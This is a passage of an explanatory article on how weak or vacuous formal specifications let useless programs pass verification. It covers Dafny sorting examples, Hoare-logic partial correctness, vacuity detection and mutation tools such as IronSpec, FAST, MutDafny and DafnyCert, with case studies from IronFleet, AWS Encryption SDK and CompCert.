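# Searching for trivial or wrong programs that satisfy a formal specification

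## How a useless program can satisfy a specification

A formal specification is a statement of what a program must do, written in a language exact enough for a machine to check the program against it. A specification for a single function usually has a precondition, which the input must meet for the guarantee to apply, such as "the divisor is not zero", and a postcondition, which the output must then meet. A verifier checks a proof that the program meets its specification for every input that meets the precondition. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, Verus is a verifier for Rust, and Nagini is one for Python. Lean is a general language for machine-checked mathematics that people also use to prove properties of programs.

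Testing gives a weaker guarantee than proof, because a test suite runs the program on finitely many inputs and the program may still fail on others. But a proof can only be as good as its specification. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) distinguishes a specification, which describes what the code should do, from verification, which checks that the code does it. Successful verification establishes that the code matches the specification, but not that the specification matches what the user wanted. No tool can settle that alone because, as Lahiri also argues, the user is the only authority on what they wanted.

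A specification can be so loose that a program passes without doing any of the intended work. Such a program is called a degenerate implementation. One way to check for this fault is to try to write a degenerate implementation and run it through the verifier. The person, tool or language model that tries this is called the attacker.

### One sorting function, several specifications

Take a function that should sort a list of integers. Suppose its author writes down the property that comes to mind first, that the output is in ascending order, and stops there. In Dafny the whole specification is the line that starts with `ensures`:

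```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

This function ignores its input and returns the empty list. The verifier correctly accepts it because it satisfies the specification. "Ascending" is a claim about every pair of positions in the output, and the empty list has no pairs, so the claim is true for any input.

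The obvious fix is to also require the output to have the same length as the input. This rules out the empty list, but a list of zeros of the right length still passes. For the input [3, 1, 2], the function returns [0, 0, 0], where no element is smaller than the one before it. *Choosing properties in practice, part 1*, a tutorial on property-based testing from F# for Fun and Profit, describes an imaginary hostile programmer who cheats in nearly the same two ways. That programmer's second program repeats the first element of the input as often as needed, so [1, 2, 3] becomes [1, 1, 1]. This is slightly harder to spot than zeros, because at least one value in the output comes from the input and the answer is correct for a one-element list.

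A third clause rules out both programs by requiring the output to be a permutation of the input, meaning that it contains the same values, each the same number of times. The empty list fails this for any non-empty input, and the zeros fail it for [3, 1, 2]. The number of times matters because if the clause required only that the two lists have the same length and that every value in one appear somewhere in the other, [1, 2, 2] would be an acceptable way to sort [1, 1, 2].

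No clause is sufficient on its own. If the specification requires only that the output be a permutation of the input, a program can return its input unchanged. The table lists the allowed outputs for one input under each version of the specification.

| Postcondition | Allowed outputs for [3, 1, 2] | A useless program that passes |
|---|---|---|
| true (no condition) | any list | any program that returns a list |
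| ascending | every ascending list, the empty one included | return the empty list |
| ascending, same length | every ascending list of three integers | return zeros |
| permutation | six orderings | return the input unchanged |
| ascending, permutation | [1, 2, 3] | none |

A permutation always has the right length, so the permutation clause makes the length clause redundant. Authors often keep it anyway. The specification for a heap sort in *WybeCoder* (2026), a system in which a language model writes code together with its proofs, has all three clauses, and the redundancy is harmless.

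Real theorems have the form shown in the first row of the table. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) includes a machine-checked theorem about a function that reorders one array to follow the order of another, and its postcondition is literally "True". The theorem, whose name ends in "totality", establishes that the function returns some array instead of crashing or running forever, as long as the inputs stay within two length bounds. This is useful to know, but it doesn't show that the function sorts.

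A specification can also be too specific. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing*, a post on the blog Proofs and Intuitions, gives the example of specifying sorting as "the list that merge sort produces from the input". No useless program satisfies this specification, but it confuses the task with one method of doing it, whereas "ascending and a permutation" leaves the implementer free to use quicksort or any other method.

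### The formal picture

Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, give definitions that make "loose" precise. Let X be the set of possible inputs and Y the set of possible outputs. The precondition P is true or false of each input x. The postcondition Q is true or false of each pair of an input x and an output y. The specification is the pair (P, Q), and for each input it fixes a set of allowed outputs:

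A(x) = { y in Y : Q(x, y) is true }

A program M satisfies the specification when, for every input x that meets P, its output M(x) lies in A(x). Verification therefore establishes that the program picks one member of each set. It gives no information about what else is in the sets, and a degenerate implementation is simply a program that picks a different, useless member. Silva and colleagues sort specifications into these kinds:

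- **Strong:** at least one input meets P, and A(x) has exactly one member for every input that does.
- **Weak:** A(x) has more than one member for some input that meets P.
- **Vacuous:** no input meets P.
- **Infeasible:** A(x) is empty for some input that meets P.

A specification is weak if it allows more than one output for even a single input. For example, a sorting specification is weak if it is exact for lists of up to a thousand elements but loose for longer ones, and an attacker only needs a program that misbehaves on the longer lists. A specification can also be both weak and infeasible, because it may allow two outputs for one input and none for another.

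A specification is vacuous if its precondition P is a contradiction, such as requiring a list to be strictly increasing and also to contain the same value twice. No input satisfies P, so every program passes. Proofs and Intuitions describes this as one of two extremes that certify any program. The other is the postcondition "true", which every output satisfies.

In these definitions, Y includes both the value the program returns and any memory it is allowed to change, so a specification for an in-place sort is weak if it has an exact condition on the return value but no condition on the array. The definitions also assume deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. For a randomised program, two different outputs would not show that two different programs satisfy the specification.

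### Programs that never answer

All of this assumes that the program returns something, but the logic that most verifiers descend from, which Tony Hoare published in 1969, doesn't require it to. That logic uses statements of the form {P} C {Q}. Originally, such a statement meant that if P holds at the start and the program C finishes, then Q holds at the end. This is called partial correctness. A program that never finishes satisfies any such statement, because it has no end state that could violate Q.

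*Hoare Logic, Part I*, a chapter of the textbook *Software Foundations*, proves that the program C, "while true, do nothing", satisfies {P} C {Q} for every precondition P and postcondition Q. The proof uses only the ordinary rule for loops. When a loop ends, its condition must be false. Here the condition is the constant "true", so "true" would have to be false when the loop ends. Any Q follows from this contradiction, including "the output is a sorted permutation of the input". So under partial correctness, a useless program does satisfy the specification in the last row of the table above.

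The same gap can go unnoticed in a sensible program. To divide x by y, both non-negative integers, a program can start with remainder r = x and quotient q = 0, then repeatedly subtract y from r and add 1 to q as long as y ≤ r. The postcondition is that x = r + y × q and r < y. Partial correctness can be proved without a precondition, so the proof also covers y = 0, where the loop subtracts 0 forever. No output could satisfy the postcondition in that case, because r would have to be a non-negative integer less than 0. The specification is therefore infeasible in the sense above, but the proof still succeeds because the loop never terminates when y = 0.

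Total correctness closes this gap. Manna and Pnueli (1975), in *Axiomatic Approach to Total Correctness of Programs*, define a totally correct program as one that terminates and is logically correct, and they extend Hoare's method to prove both. With termination required, the division proof needs the precondition y > 0. Dafny likewise accepts an ordinary method only if it can show that the method terminates on every allowed input. Requiring termination still doesn't rule out trivial programs that terminate, such as one that always returns the empty list.

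Requiring termination doesn't work for programs that are supposed to run indefinitely, such as servers, controllers and operating systems. People specify these programs with conditions on whole runs, and distinguish safety properties (something bad never happens) from liveness properties (something good eventually does). If a cash machine's only requirement is that it never pays out without a correct PIN, an unplugged one meets it. A run violates a safety property at some identifiable moment, and a machine that takes no action never reaches such a moment. An endless loop likewise satisfies partial correctness, which only forbids stopping with a wrong answer.

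"No customer waits longer than sixty seconds" is formally a safety property too, because it forbids a bad event, but the unplugged machine violates it. Doing nothing satisfies a requirement that forbids only bad actions, but not one that also forbids missing a deadline.

### Freedom on purpose

A specification does not always need to be strong. Consider a function that finds a route through a road map. Two routes lead from A to D, one through B and one through C, and each uses two roads. The natural specification is that the output is a route from start to goal and that no other route has fewer roads. For this map the allowed set has two members, so the specification is weak by the definition above, but both members are good answers. An author could make the specification strong by adding "and the first such route in alphabetical order", but this would reject a good program that goes through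 C and give the implementer unnecessary work.

Small changes to the wording turn this harmless freedom into a loophole. If the author leaves out the part about fewer roads, any detour passes. This is an easy omission because, as F# for Fun and Profit notes, checking that a path works is simple, while checking that it is the shortest may be infeasible. Another natural wording is "if the output is a route, then no route is shorter". A program that always answers "no route" satisfies it, unless a further clause limits that answer to maps on which no route exists.

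A proof can in principle settle whether a specification allows several outputs, because that depends only on the specification. Whether one of those outputs is unwanted depends on intent. Silva and colleagues call labels of the first kind intrinsic and labels of the second kind extrinsic, and the two can occur in any combination. For example, "the output is the empty list" is a strong specification, but every program that satisfies it is useless as a sorting function. A weak specification can still be good, because it is too weak for its purpose only if it allows an output that was not intended.

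A sorting specification can leave unclear whether the order of tied elements matters. *Djinnlang* (2026) is a programming language whose compiler uses a language model to write code that meets a specification. The model has to prove that the sorting specification allows only one output, which requires showing that "less than or equal" is a total order on the elements. This is true for integers but not for customer records compared by surname, because two customers named Smith can come out in either order. Either order may be fine, but a clerk who has already sorted the list by first name may expect the Smiths to stay in that order.

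Lahiri reports a case with both kinds of looseness. GPT-4 wrote a Dafny specification for a function that returns the elements two arrays have in common, and expert reviewers labelled it "strong". It required every element of the result to appear in both arrays and the result to contain no repeats. The empty list meets both conditions. The repair turned a one-way implication into a two-way one, so that every shared element must also appear in the result. The repaired version still leaves the order open. If the arrays share 2 and 3, then [2, 3] and [3, 2] both pass, which is fine for a user who thinks of the result as a set.

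Lahiri uses "soundness" to mean that a specification does not reject correct behaviour, and "completeness" to mean that it rejects incorrect behaviour. Other papers swap the two terms. Calling a specification "too strong" when it rejects correct behaviour and "too weak" when it accepts incorrect behaviour avoids the confusion.

### The search in four steps

An attack on a specification goes through the same cycle whether a person, a script or a language model carries it out.

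1. **Write a candidate.** The attacker reads the specification and writes a program that looks likely to pass without doing the job. Constants, empty collections and the unchanged input are cheap first guesses. A subtler candidate works properly on most inputs and goes wrong on a few.
2. **Verify it.** The candidate goes through the verifier against the untouched specification. A pass is conclusive as long as the attacker has not smuggled in an unproved assumption. A failure is less informative, because verifiers also reject programs that do satisfy the specification when they cannot find the proof.
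3. **Show that it is wrong.** A different program that verifies may just be quicksort in place of merge sort, or the route through C. The attacker needs an input on which the program gives a bad output, and something has to decide that the output is bad: tests, a fuller specification, a person, or a reference implementation (a program that people take to be correct). Whatever plays this part is the oracle. The verified wrong program together with the evidence against it is a witness.
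4. **Repair the specification.** Someone adds or tightens a clause so that the candidate no longer verifies. They then check that the intended program still does, in case the repair was too strong, and the attacker starts again.

In the sorting example, the zeros program is the candidate, [3, 1, 2] is the input that exposes it, and the permutation clause is the repair. Most of the difficulty is in the third step, and the verifier cannot help with it because it has already accepted the program.

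One repair to a specification is often not enough. F# for Fun and Profit's *The Enterprise Developer from Hell* (2014) follows several rounds of attack and repair for a function that should add two numbers. (The properties are tested on random inputs rather than proved, but the back-and-forth is the same.) The first property is that the order of the two numbers makes no difference, and multiplication passes. The tester then requires that adding 1 twice equal adding 2, but a function that always returns 0 passes both tests. The tester next requires that adding 0 change nothing, and believes that only correct programs can now pass. But a function that adds when either number is below ten and multiplies otherwise passes all three tests. It fails a test of associativity, the rule that grouping makes no difference, because with 8, 2 and 10 it gives 100 under one grouping and 20 under the other.

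That story is also a reason to separate the roles of attacker and implementer. Someone who has just written a proper sorting function has a sorted permutation in mind and reads "ascending" to mean that. Most people who write programs that work only in special cases do so without noticing; in the article's words, "we are often unaware of the assumptions we make". The two roles also have different incentives, since an implementer can use a loophole to finish the job early, while an attacker succeeds only by reporting it.

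A shared misreading is harder to deal with. Lahiri gives the example of a request to "remove duplicates" from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], which could mean returning [1, 2, 3, 4] or, if every repeated number should be removed entirely, [1, 3, 4]. If a language model settles on the wrong reading and then writes the specification, the code and the attack, all three will agree. Using a separate attacker only partly solves this, since two models (or two people) can easily misread a sentence in the same way.

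The attacker does not need to be trustworthy, because the verifier checks the candidate program and anyone can run it on the offending input and look at the output. A careless or dishonest attacker can miss a fault, but will find it hard to invent one if the oracle is sound.

### Mutation testing and vacuity checks

Mutation testing, which dates from the 1970s and is older than most of the tools above, uses deliberately wrong programs to probe a test suite. Testers make many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as a "less than" turned into "less than or equal", and run the test suite on every copy, or mutant. If the tests still pass, either the change made no difference to the program's behaviour or the tests have a gap. When a specification replaces the test suite and a verifier replaces the test runner, a surviving mutant is a candidate of the kind sought in the first step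 of the search, and nobody has to devise it by hand. Silva and colleagues automate this for Dafny and pair each surviving mutant with an input that exposes it, as a certificate of the specification's weakness. Other researchers have made wrong changes by hand in large verified systems.

Hardware engineers met the same problem in model checking, in which a tool checks all the possible behaviours of a circuit design against a property. A standard property is "every request is eventually followed by a grant". As *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* explains, a design in which no request is ever sent satisfies this property vacuously. The tool reports a pass, so an engineer who forgot to connect the request line can miss the mistake.

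In 1997, Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa described a method for detecting vacuous passes. They reported that typically 20 per cent of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that in their experience these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the design's environment. The figure comes from one laboratory's first runs on hardware, so it does not carry over to finished specifications or to software. It does suggest that vacuous passes were routine among professionals trying to get their specifications right.

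"Vacuous" has a slightly different meaning here. A vacuous specification in the earlier sense has a precondition that no input can meet, so every program satisfies it. The request-and-grant property is reasonable, but a particular design satisfies it only because no request is ever sent. To detect this, the checker looks for a part of the property that doesn't affect the result. It can replace "is eventually followed by a grant" with something impossible, which reduces the property to "no request is ever sent", and check the design again. If the design still passes, the grants were irrelevant. A design can also satisfy the original property by issuing grants repeatedly, whether or not there are requests, which is usually less alarming.

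Beer's group also had the tool produce an "interesting witness", a run of the design that satisfies the property and contains a request, to show engineers the property at work. In the search for wrong programs, a witness instead exposes a flaw in the specification. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* later extended the method from a limited class of properties to the much larger temporal logic CTL*. Vacuity checking alters the specification and keeps the system fixed. The search for wrong programs does the reverse, which is why it needs an attacker.

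## Wrong changes that still verified in human-written systems

Specialists usually write the specifications of large verified systems, but these are harder to check by eye than a sorting specification, where a careful reader would probably notice a missing clause. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three such systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in which several servers cooperate over a network that can lose, delay or repeat messages. The researchers spent more than eight months reading code and specifications and running tests. They found no faults in the verified protocols, which are notoriously hard to implement correctly, but they found 16 bugs elsewhere: 11 in the unverified code that connects the protocols to the network and the disk, three in the verification tools, and two in the specifications.

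### Seven lines of IronFleet

*IronFleet*, by Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues, describes a method for building distributed systems together with their proofs. One system built this way is a server library that runs copies of the same program on several machines, so that clients see what looks like one reliable server. A client that gets no reply can't tell whether the request or the reply was lost, so it sends the request again. The server therefore has to recognise repeats. Usually, each client numbers its requests and the server remembers the numbers. If the server doesn't recognise a repeat, a counter that the client meant to increase by 1 may go up by 2.

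IronFleet's code detected duplicate requests, but its specification omitted exactly-once semantics, the requirement that each request takes effect once, however many copies of it arrive. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the detection by changing seven lines, and the patched server still verified against the original specification. They also confirmed the gap by combining IronFleet's specification with that of its example application, a counter, and proving in Dafny that a single counter operation could leave the counter in any state.

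The developers agreed that the specification lacked the clause but did not consider this a bug. IronFleet guarantees linearizability, roughly that the copies together behave like one server handling one request at a time, and the developers understood this not to include exactly-once semantics. They said they had known about the omission and that the application running on the library could filter out repeats, and they added a comment to the source code saying so. Fonseca and colleagues still count it as a bug, because applications generally rely on such a library for this guarantee and would produce incorrect results without it. They also note that the omission was not obvious to them at first. The released server did filter repeats, so the omission harmed no users, but the proof would not have detected a later edit that broke the filter.

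The researchers also tried to find the patch automatically. Their tool randomly changes Dafny code by altering part of a condition, blocking an update to a data structure, or commenting out a statement. They ran it on three functions in turn, and it needed on average 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts to produce a change that disabled the filter and still verified. The larger numbers are partly due to IronFleet describing each step in both the protocol and the implementation, since a change verifies only if both descriptions change together. The researchers already knew which functions to target, so these figures don't measure how long a search without that knowledge would take.

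The other specification bug was in an example client for Chapar, a data store. In the example, one user uploads a photo and then posts the word "Uploaded". Anyone who can see the post should also be able to see the photo. The check for this ran only when the post read "Uploaded", but it tested whether the post was empty, so it always passed, even if the store had lost every photo. The fix was to test the photo instead.

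A bug in IronFleet's build tool could mislead a search for wrong programs. When the underlying prover crashed, the tool reported success for any program, even one that asserted "false". A wrong program that passes because of such a crash is not evidence that the specification is flawed. An attacker can detect this problem by also submitting a program that should fail.

### IronSpec's three kinds of check

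Manos Kapritsos, one of IronFleet's developers, later worked with Goldweber, Yu and colleagues on *IronSpec*, a general tool for testing specifications. The tool extends Dafny and combines two automatic methods with a manual one.

The simplest is a sanity check of about 300 lines of code, which looks at a method's inputs, outputs and postconditions without running the verifier. It raises a high-severity flag if no postcondition mentions any input, or if no postcondition restricts any output. The "ascending" specification for sorting triggers this flag because it never mentions the list to be sorted. The check raises a medium flag if the postconditions restrict only part of the output, and a low flag if they depend on only part of the input.

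IronSpec's mutation testing needs a finished program with a proof. It keeps the program fixed and makes small changes to the specification, looking for a more demanding one that the program also meets. Let Q be the original postcondition and Q′ the changed one. IronSpec discards a change if Q implies Q′, since the program then meets Q′ automatically, or if the change makes the specification trivially true. For each remaining change, it reruns the whole proof. If the proof passes, there may be outputs that the original specification allows but the program never produces, because they satisfy Q but not Q′. A person has to decide whether those outputs are acceptable.

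In Lahiri's example of finding the elements that two arrays share, the specification accepted the empty list until a one-way condition was made two-way. If a mutation happens to make that change, a correct program passes under both versions, but one that always returns the empty list passes only under the original, which shows the tester the loophole. The method misses a fault that the program shares with the specification, because the two then don't differ and no mutant survives.

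The manual method is a "spec-testing proof", a small theorem about particular inputs and outputs. For example, a tester might claim that the sorting specification rejects the output [42, 500] for the input [42, 1, 500]. If the specification only asks for ascending order, the verifier fails to prove this. The failure is ambiguous, since Dafny also fails on true claims that need more guidance. Goldweber and colleagues therefore recommend trying the opposite claim before doing any more work. Here the verifier proves at once that the specification accepts [42, 500], which shows that the specification is too weak. They wrote 70 of these proofs for deliberately faulty variants of five small specifications, and the proofs exposed every fault. Only 21 needed extra guidance, on average 1.7 lines each.

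### Ten bugs in six projects

The full evaluation of IronSpec covered 14 specifications. Goldweber and colleagues wrote six and planted faults in them, and took two more with planted faults from earlier research. The other six came from open-source verified projects, and IronSpec helped find ten bugs in these, with at least one in every project.

| Project | Bugs | What gave the first hint | What was wrong |
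|---|---|---|---|
| TrueSat, a solver for logical formulas | 2 | sanity check | a method could ignore its input; another left part of its output open |
| Eth2.0, rules for the Ethereum blockchain | 1 | sanity check | part of the output was unrestricted |
| AWS Encryption SDK | 2 | sanity check | encryption and decryption could return one zero byte |
| QBFT, an agreement protocol for blockchains | 3 | spec-testing proofs | a faulty model of dishonest participants |
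| Distributed Validator, another Ethereum protocol | 1 | mutation | too few limits on what a dishonest participant could sign |
| daisy-nfsd, a file server | 1 | mutation | two operations could always return an error |

The encryption bug admits the most plainly useless program. The AWS Encryption SDK is Amazon's library for encrypting data, and its Dafny version serves as a reference for versions in other languages. Its `Encrypt` method returns a record with many fields, but the postconditions restricted only some of them. The internal methods that `Encrypt` calls had postconditions of their own, but the specification did not make these visible to outside callers. The sanity check raised a medium flag. The following miniature is not Amazon's code but has the same kind of fault:

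```
datatype Result = Result(ciphertext: seq<bv8>, algorithm: int)

method Encrypt(message: seq<bv8>, algorithm: int) returns (r: Result)
  ensures r.algorithm == algorithm
{
  r := Result([0], algorithm);
}
```

The postcondition correctly requires the record to name the algorithm that the caller chose, but it doesn't constrain the ciphertext. The program therefore returns one zero byte for every message, so nobody can recover the original. Goldweber and colleagues confirmed the fault in the real library by writing an equally trivial `Encrypt`, which passed verification. The specification of `Decrypt` had a matching gap that allowed a zero byte as the decrypted message. The library's actual code appeared to be correct.

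Goldweber and colleagues advise specifying every field of a complex output. This is difficult for a ciphertext, because encryption normally involves randomness, so there is no single right answer. A natural clause would require that decrypting the ciphertext give back the message, which excludes the zero byte. But `Encrypt` and `Decrypt` would also satisfy this clause if both returned their input unchanged, and the message would then travel unencrypted.

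The QBFT bugs were harder to see because they partly cancelled out. QBFT lets a group of computers agree on the next block of a blockchain even if some of them are dishonest, so its specification includes a model of what a dishonest computer can do. This model was too strict because it let a dishonest computer copy other computers' signatures only from certain kinds of message. It was also too permissive because a dishonest computer could forge honest computers' signatures by attaching ones it had never received. When Goldweber and colleagues removed the restriction on copying, the proof of the whole system failed, and they constructed a case in which the protocol broke its safety guarantee. The third bug was a helper function with so few conditions that even an honest computer could send a message with a full set of signatures straight away. Looking for a missing postcondition would not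 have revealed these bugs, since the faults lay in the assumptions about the system's surroundings.

The developers confirmed all ten bugs, although the daisy-nfsd developers already knew about theirs. Six projects are too few to estimate how common such gaps are, and the number of bugs that IronSpec missed is unknown. Each of the four bugs behind medium flags took less than an hour to pin down, and the one in daisy-nfsd took one to two hours. Mutation testing is slower on big systems. A single run of QBFT's proof can take about an hour, and testing three parts of its specification took 80 to 162 minutes each on a cluster of 21 machines. Across all 14 specifications, 61 mutants survived, and Goldweber and colleagues judged 13 of them to be false alarms.

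### FAST, with the project's tests as judge

Like MutDafny and DafnyCert, which work on Dafny, the tool in Ji and Xu's *Finding Specification Blind Spots via Fuzz Testing* changes the program instead of the specification. The tool, FAST, might turn a plus into a minus, drop a "not", alter a constant or swap the two branches of a condition. It then runs the verifier on the changed program with the original specification. A changed program that still verifies may be acceptable, so FAST uses the project's existing tests as an oracle to check whether it is wrong.

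| Result of the project's tests | What FAST concludes |
|---|---|
| The changed program fails a test | The specification has an unintended gap |
| It passes, and the tests cover the changed behaviour | The specification allows this on purpose |
| It passes, but the tests don't cover the changed behaviour | A person has to decide |

Ji and Xu reason that the specification, the code and the tests all come from the same requirements, but are written by people who think differently and so are unlikely to forget the same thing. In both projects they studied, a dedicated team of formal methods experts wrote the specifications separately from the programmers.

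One project was the Diem Payment Network, a set of programs for handling payments on a blockchain. FAST found 404 places to make a change and tried one random change at each, along with some combinations of up to three. Sixteen of the changed programs passed verification. Ji and Xu confirmed that 13 of them revealed real gaps in the specifications, which now have clauses to close them. The other three were harmless. In one, FAST changed "greater than or equal" to "greater than" in a rule for reducing a balance, but both branches gave zero when the two values were equal. The other two changed one factor in a product while the other factor was still zero.

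The most serious gap resembles IronFleet's. A Diem account has a sequence number that must increase by 1 after each transaction. FAST changed the 1 to a 0, so the number never increased, and the program still verified. Anyone could then have resubmitted an old signed transaction, and the network would have carried it out again. A unit test caught the change. A clause requiring the new number to equal the old one plus 1 fixed the gap.

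The tests were less reliable than this example suggests. Only eight of the 13 gaps made a test fail, and four of those did so only after the project had added a new kind of test. Neither the verifier nor the tests detected the other five, so the experts and the testers had overlooked the same things.

The other project was s2n, Amazon's implementation of TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic. It has 6,772 places to make a change, and one verification run takes tens of minutes, so FAST used an evolutionary search instead of trying every change. FAST scores even the changed programs that fail to verify, and gives a better score to those that remove some of their parent's verification errors or reveal new kinds. It then makes further changes to the programs with the best scores. After 72 hours it had found 348 changed programs that still verified, 327 of them with just one change and at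 the first attempt.

One s2n function checks that a block of memory is valid, then fills it with zeros. FAST changed an operator in the check and swapped the branches that followed. Either change alone failed to verify, but together they removed the check entirely and passed.

Ji and Xu examined 22 of the 348 survivors by hand and counted 21 as gaps. Fifteen of these had failed a test. No test covered the other six, which Ji and Xu judged themselves. One of the six made the program crash by dereferencing a null pointer, although memory safety is one of s2n's main guarantees. Ji and Xu gave priority to survivors that had failed tests, so 21 out of 22 is not an estimate for the remaining 326. When they published, the s2n developers had acknowledged the reports but not yet fixed the gaps.

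FAST starts from a correct program and makes a few edits, so it mostly finds programs that are nearly right. It is unlikely to reach a one-line `Encrypt` that returns a zero byte. It can also miss gaps in a specification. Many proofs rely on hints in the code, such as a statement of what stays true throughout a loop. An edit can make a hint false even when the program still satisfies its specification. The verifier then rejects the program, so FAST doesn't report it.

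### CompCert's unlimited number

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves as the source program does. The proof relies on a formal description of how each processor works, and that description is part of the specification. PowerPC processors have an instruction that reserves memory for a function by moving a pointer a given distance. The instruction stores the distance in a 16-bit field, which can hold numbers from −32,768 to 32,767, but CompCert's description of the processor put no limit on the distance. For a function that needed a lot of memory, the compiler produced the distance −44,432. The proof covered this instruction even though it does not exist on any PowerPC processor.

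The assembler, which turns the compiler's text output into machine code, rejected the number, so the error did not reach a running program. CompCert's developers had assumed that the assembler would catch out-of-range values. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, report that similar errors later appeared in CompCert for the AArch64 processor family and in CakeML, another verified compiler. They warn that a value of the wrong size might not always cause an assembler error.

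Monniaux and Boulmé also describe a wrong change that nobody had made but that would have verified. CompCert's output includes shorthand instructions, which unverified code expands into real ones. The expansion may overwrite some of the processor's registers, and the specification lists which. For several processors, the lists were incomplete. This seems to have done no harm, because the compiler never kept lasting data in the registers missing from the lists. However, one of those registers holds the address to which a function returns. A common optimisation leaves this address in its register, without saving a copy, if the function calls no other functions. CompCert already did this in part on PowerPC. They say that if someone had added the optimisation for AArch64 or RISC-V, the compiler would have produced incorrect code while every proof still passed.

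### A compiler that refuses everything

CompCert's authors have known about another loophole from the start and have chosen to keep it. Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, treats a compiler as a function, Comp, that takes a source program S and returns either compiled code, OK(C), or an error. The compiler counts as verified if there is a formal proof of this statement:

for all S and C: if Comp(S) = OK(C), then C behaves as S does

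A compiler that returns an error for every program satisfies a specification that applies only when compilation succeeds. Leroy calls such a compiler "indeed verified, although useless", and makes the same remark in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*.

He accepts the loophole because the proof is meant to ensure that the compiler never silently produces incorrect code. He considers whether it succeeds on the programs people care about a question of quality, which ordinary testing can answer. A compiler must be free to refuse some programs, since some contain errors and others exceed what it can handle. A theorem that ruled out needless refusals would have to define which programs the compiler should accept.

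Allowing the compiler to refuse a program also makes the compiler easier to build. An unverified program can do a difficult step of the translation, and a verified checker then compares the result with the original. If the checker can't establish that they match, the compiler reports an error. Leroy proves that this combination counts as a verified compiler. No checker can recognise every correct translation, because the problem is undecidable in general, so the method depends on a theorem that allows the compiler to refuse.

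The bug in daisy-nfsd has the same form, since a file server that answers every request with an error satisfies its specification for reading file attributes and for writing. Goldweber and colleagues count this as a fault, while Leroy regards the compiler's refusals as a matter for testing. One reason to treat the two cases differently is that a programmer sees a compiler's error before the program goes into use and can change the source or try another compiler, whereas a file server's error may come when someone is trying to save their work.

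## Mutated Dafny programs as proof that a specification is weak

FAST can use a project's tests to tell a wrong program from a harmless variant, but verified Dafny programs often have no tests, so a tool that mutates them needs another way to sort the surviving mutants. MutDafny lists them for a person to inspect. DafnyCert, which builds on MutDafny, searches for an input on which a surviving mutant and the original program give different outputs. Both tools mutate programs mechanically, without a language model.

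### MutDafny and the deleted "if"

Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025), in *MutDafny*, start from a function that returns the elements two arrays have in common, the same task as in Lahiri's example. This version is slightly shortened and uses sequences instead of arrays:

```
method Shared(a: seq<int>, b: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall x :: x in r ==> x in a && x in b
  ensures forall j, k :: 0 <= j < k < |r| ==> r[j] != r[k]
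{
  r := [];
  for i := 0 to |a|
    invariant forall x :: x in r ==> x in a && x in b
    invariant forall j, k :: 0 <= j < k < |r| ==> r[j] != r[k]
  {
    if a[i] in b && a[i] !in r {    // MutDafny can delete
      r := r + [a[i]];              // these three lines
    }
  }
}
```

Without the three marked lines, the loop does nothing and the function always returns the empty list, which Dafny still accepts. Replacing the first `==>` with `<==>`, as in Lahiri's example, rules out this mutant, but Dafny then also rejects the original program until someone adds a loop invariant, a condition that stays true throughout the loop. Here the invariant is that the result contains every shared element seen so far. Repairing a specification can therefore require new proof work even when the program was already correct.

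A mutation operator is a rule for making one kind of change to a program. Amaral and colleagues collected 147 operators from mutation tools for six other languages. They dropped those that don't fit Dafny or never change a program's behaviour, merged the duplicates, and had 30 left. These include the changes FAST makes to a program's operators and constants, as well as statement deletion. To create ten more, they read 1,475 apparent bug fixes in 112 public Dafny projects and reversed recurring fixes, so that each operator puts a mistake back in. One replaces a variable with another of the same type, another swaps two arguments of a call, and a third swaps two neighbouring statements.

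Some mutants fail for reasons unrelated to the postcondition. If a mutation operator turns a multiplication into a division, Dafny requires a proof that the divisor isn't zero. If it inserts a jump that skips the update of a loop counter, Dafny can no longer prove that the loop ends. A high rate of rejected mutants is therefore weaker evidence that the specification is strong than it seems.

MutDafny produced 118,458 mutants of 794 programs, most of them from DafnyBench, a public collection of Dafny code. Dafny rejected 76,517 and accepted 30,459, and the rest either didn't compile or ran out of time. Of the survivors, 19,424 were in methods or functions with no postcondition of their own. That left 11,035, too many to read, so Amaral and colleagues picked 24 files at random and inspected the 284 survivors there:

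- 157 behaved exactly like the original program.
- 77 pointed to a weak specification.
- 50 remained unclear.

The 77 useful mutants came from only five specifications. Three of these accepted the empty list, including the one above. Another, for inserting a value into a search tree, required the result to be a valid search tree but didn't require it to contain the new value, so a program could return the tree unchanged. The fifth, for adding up the common divisors of two numbers, required only that no common divisor exceed the sum.

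The inspection took one person eight hours, or about 1.7 minutes per mutant. At that rate, inspecting all 11,035 mutants would take more than 300 hours, and over half of that time would be spent on harmless ones.

### A certificate of weakness

DafnyCert removes most of this work by producing a certificate of weakness, which consists of another program that verifies against the unchanged specification and an input on which the two programs give different outputs. Silva and colleagues ran the tool on 3,910 methods. Of these, 218 came from Dafny-Synthesis, a set of short methods that language models wrote for programming exercises. The other 3,692 came from a larger benchmark described in *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026), for which Claude turned problems from the practice site LeetCode into Dafny.

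One VeriEquivBench method, AddMinimumRungs, works out how many rungs a ladder needs so that no step is longer than a given distance. Its inputs are the heights of the existing rungs and that distance. The preconditions require at least one rung, heights that are positive and strictly increasing, and a distance of at least 1. The only postcondition is that the result is not negative, although the benchmark labels the specification strong. The original program climbs the ladder and, for every gap longer than the distance, adds (gap − 1) / distance rungs, rounded down. DafnyCert replaced all of this with one line:

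```
result := 0;
```

Dafny accepts the new program because 0 is not negative. DafnyCert then found an input on which the two programs disagree, a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1. A climber who can rise only one unit at a time needs new rungs at every height from 1 to 462, so the original program returns 462, while the mutant returns 0.

To prove that such a certificate shows the specification is weak, let M be the original program, M′ the mutant and x₀ the input. As before, P is the precondition, Q the postcondition and A(x) the set of allowed outputs for x.

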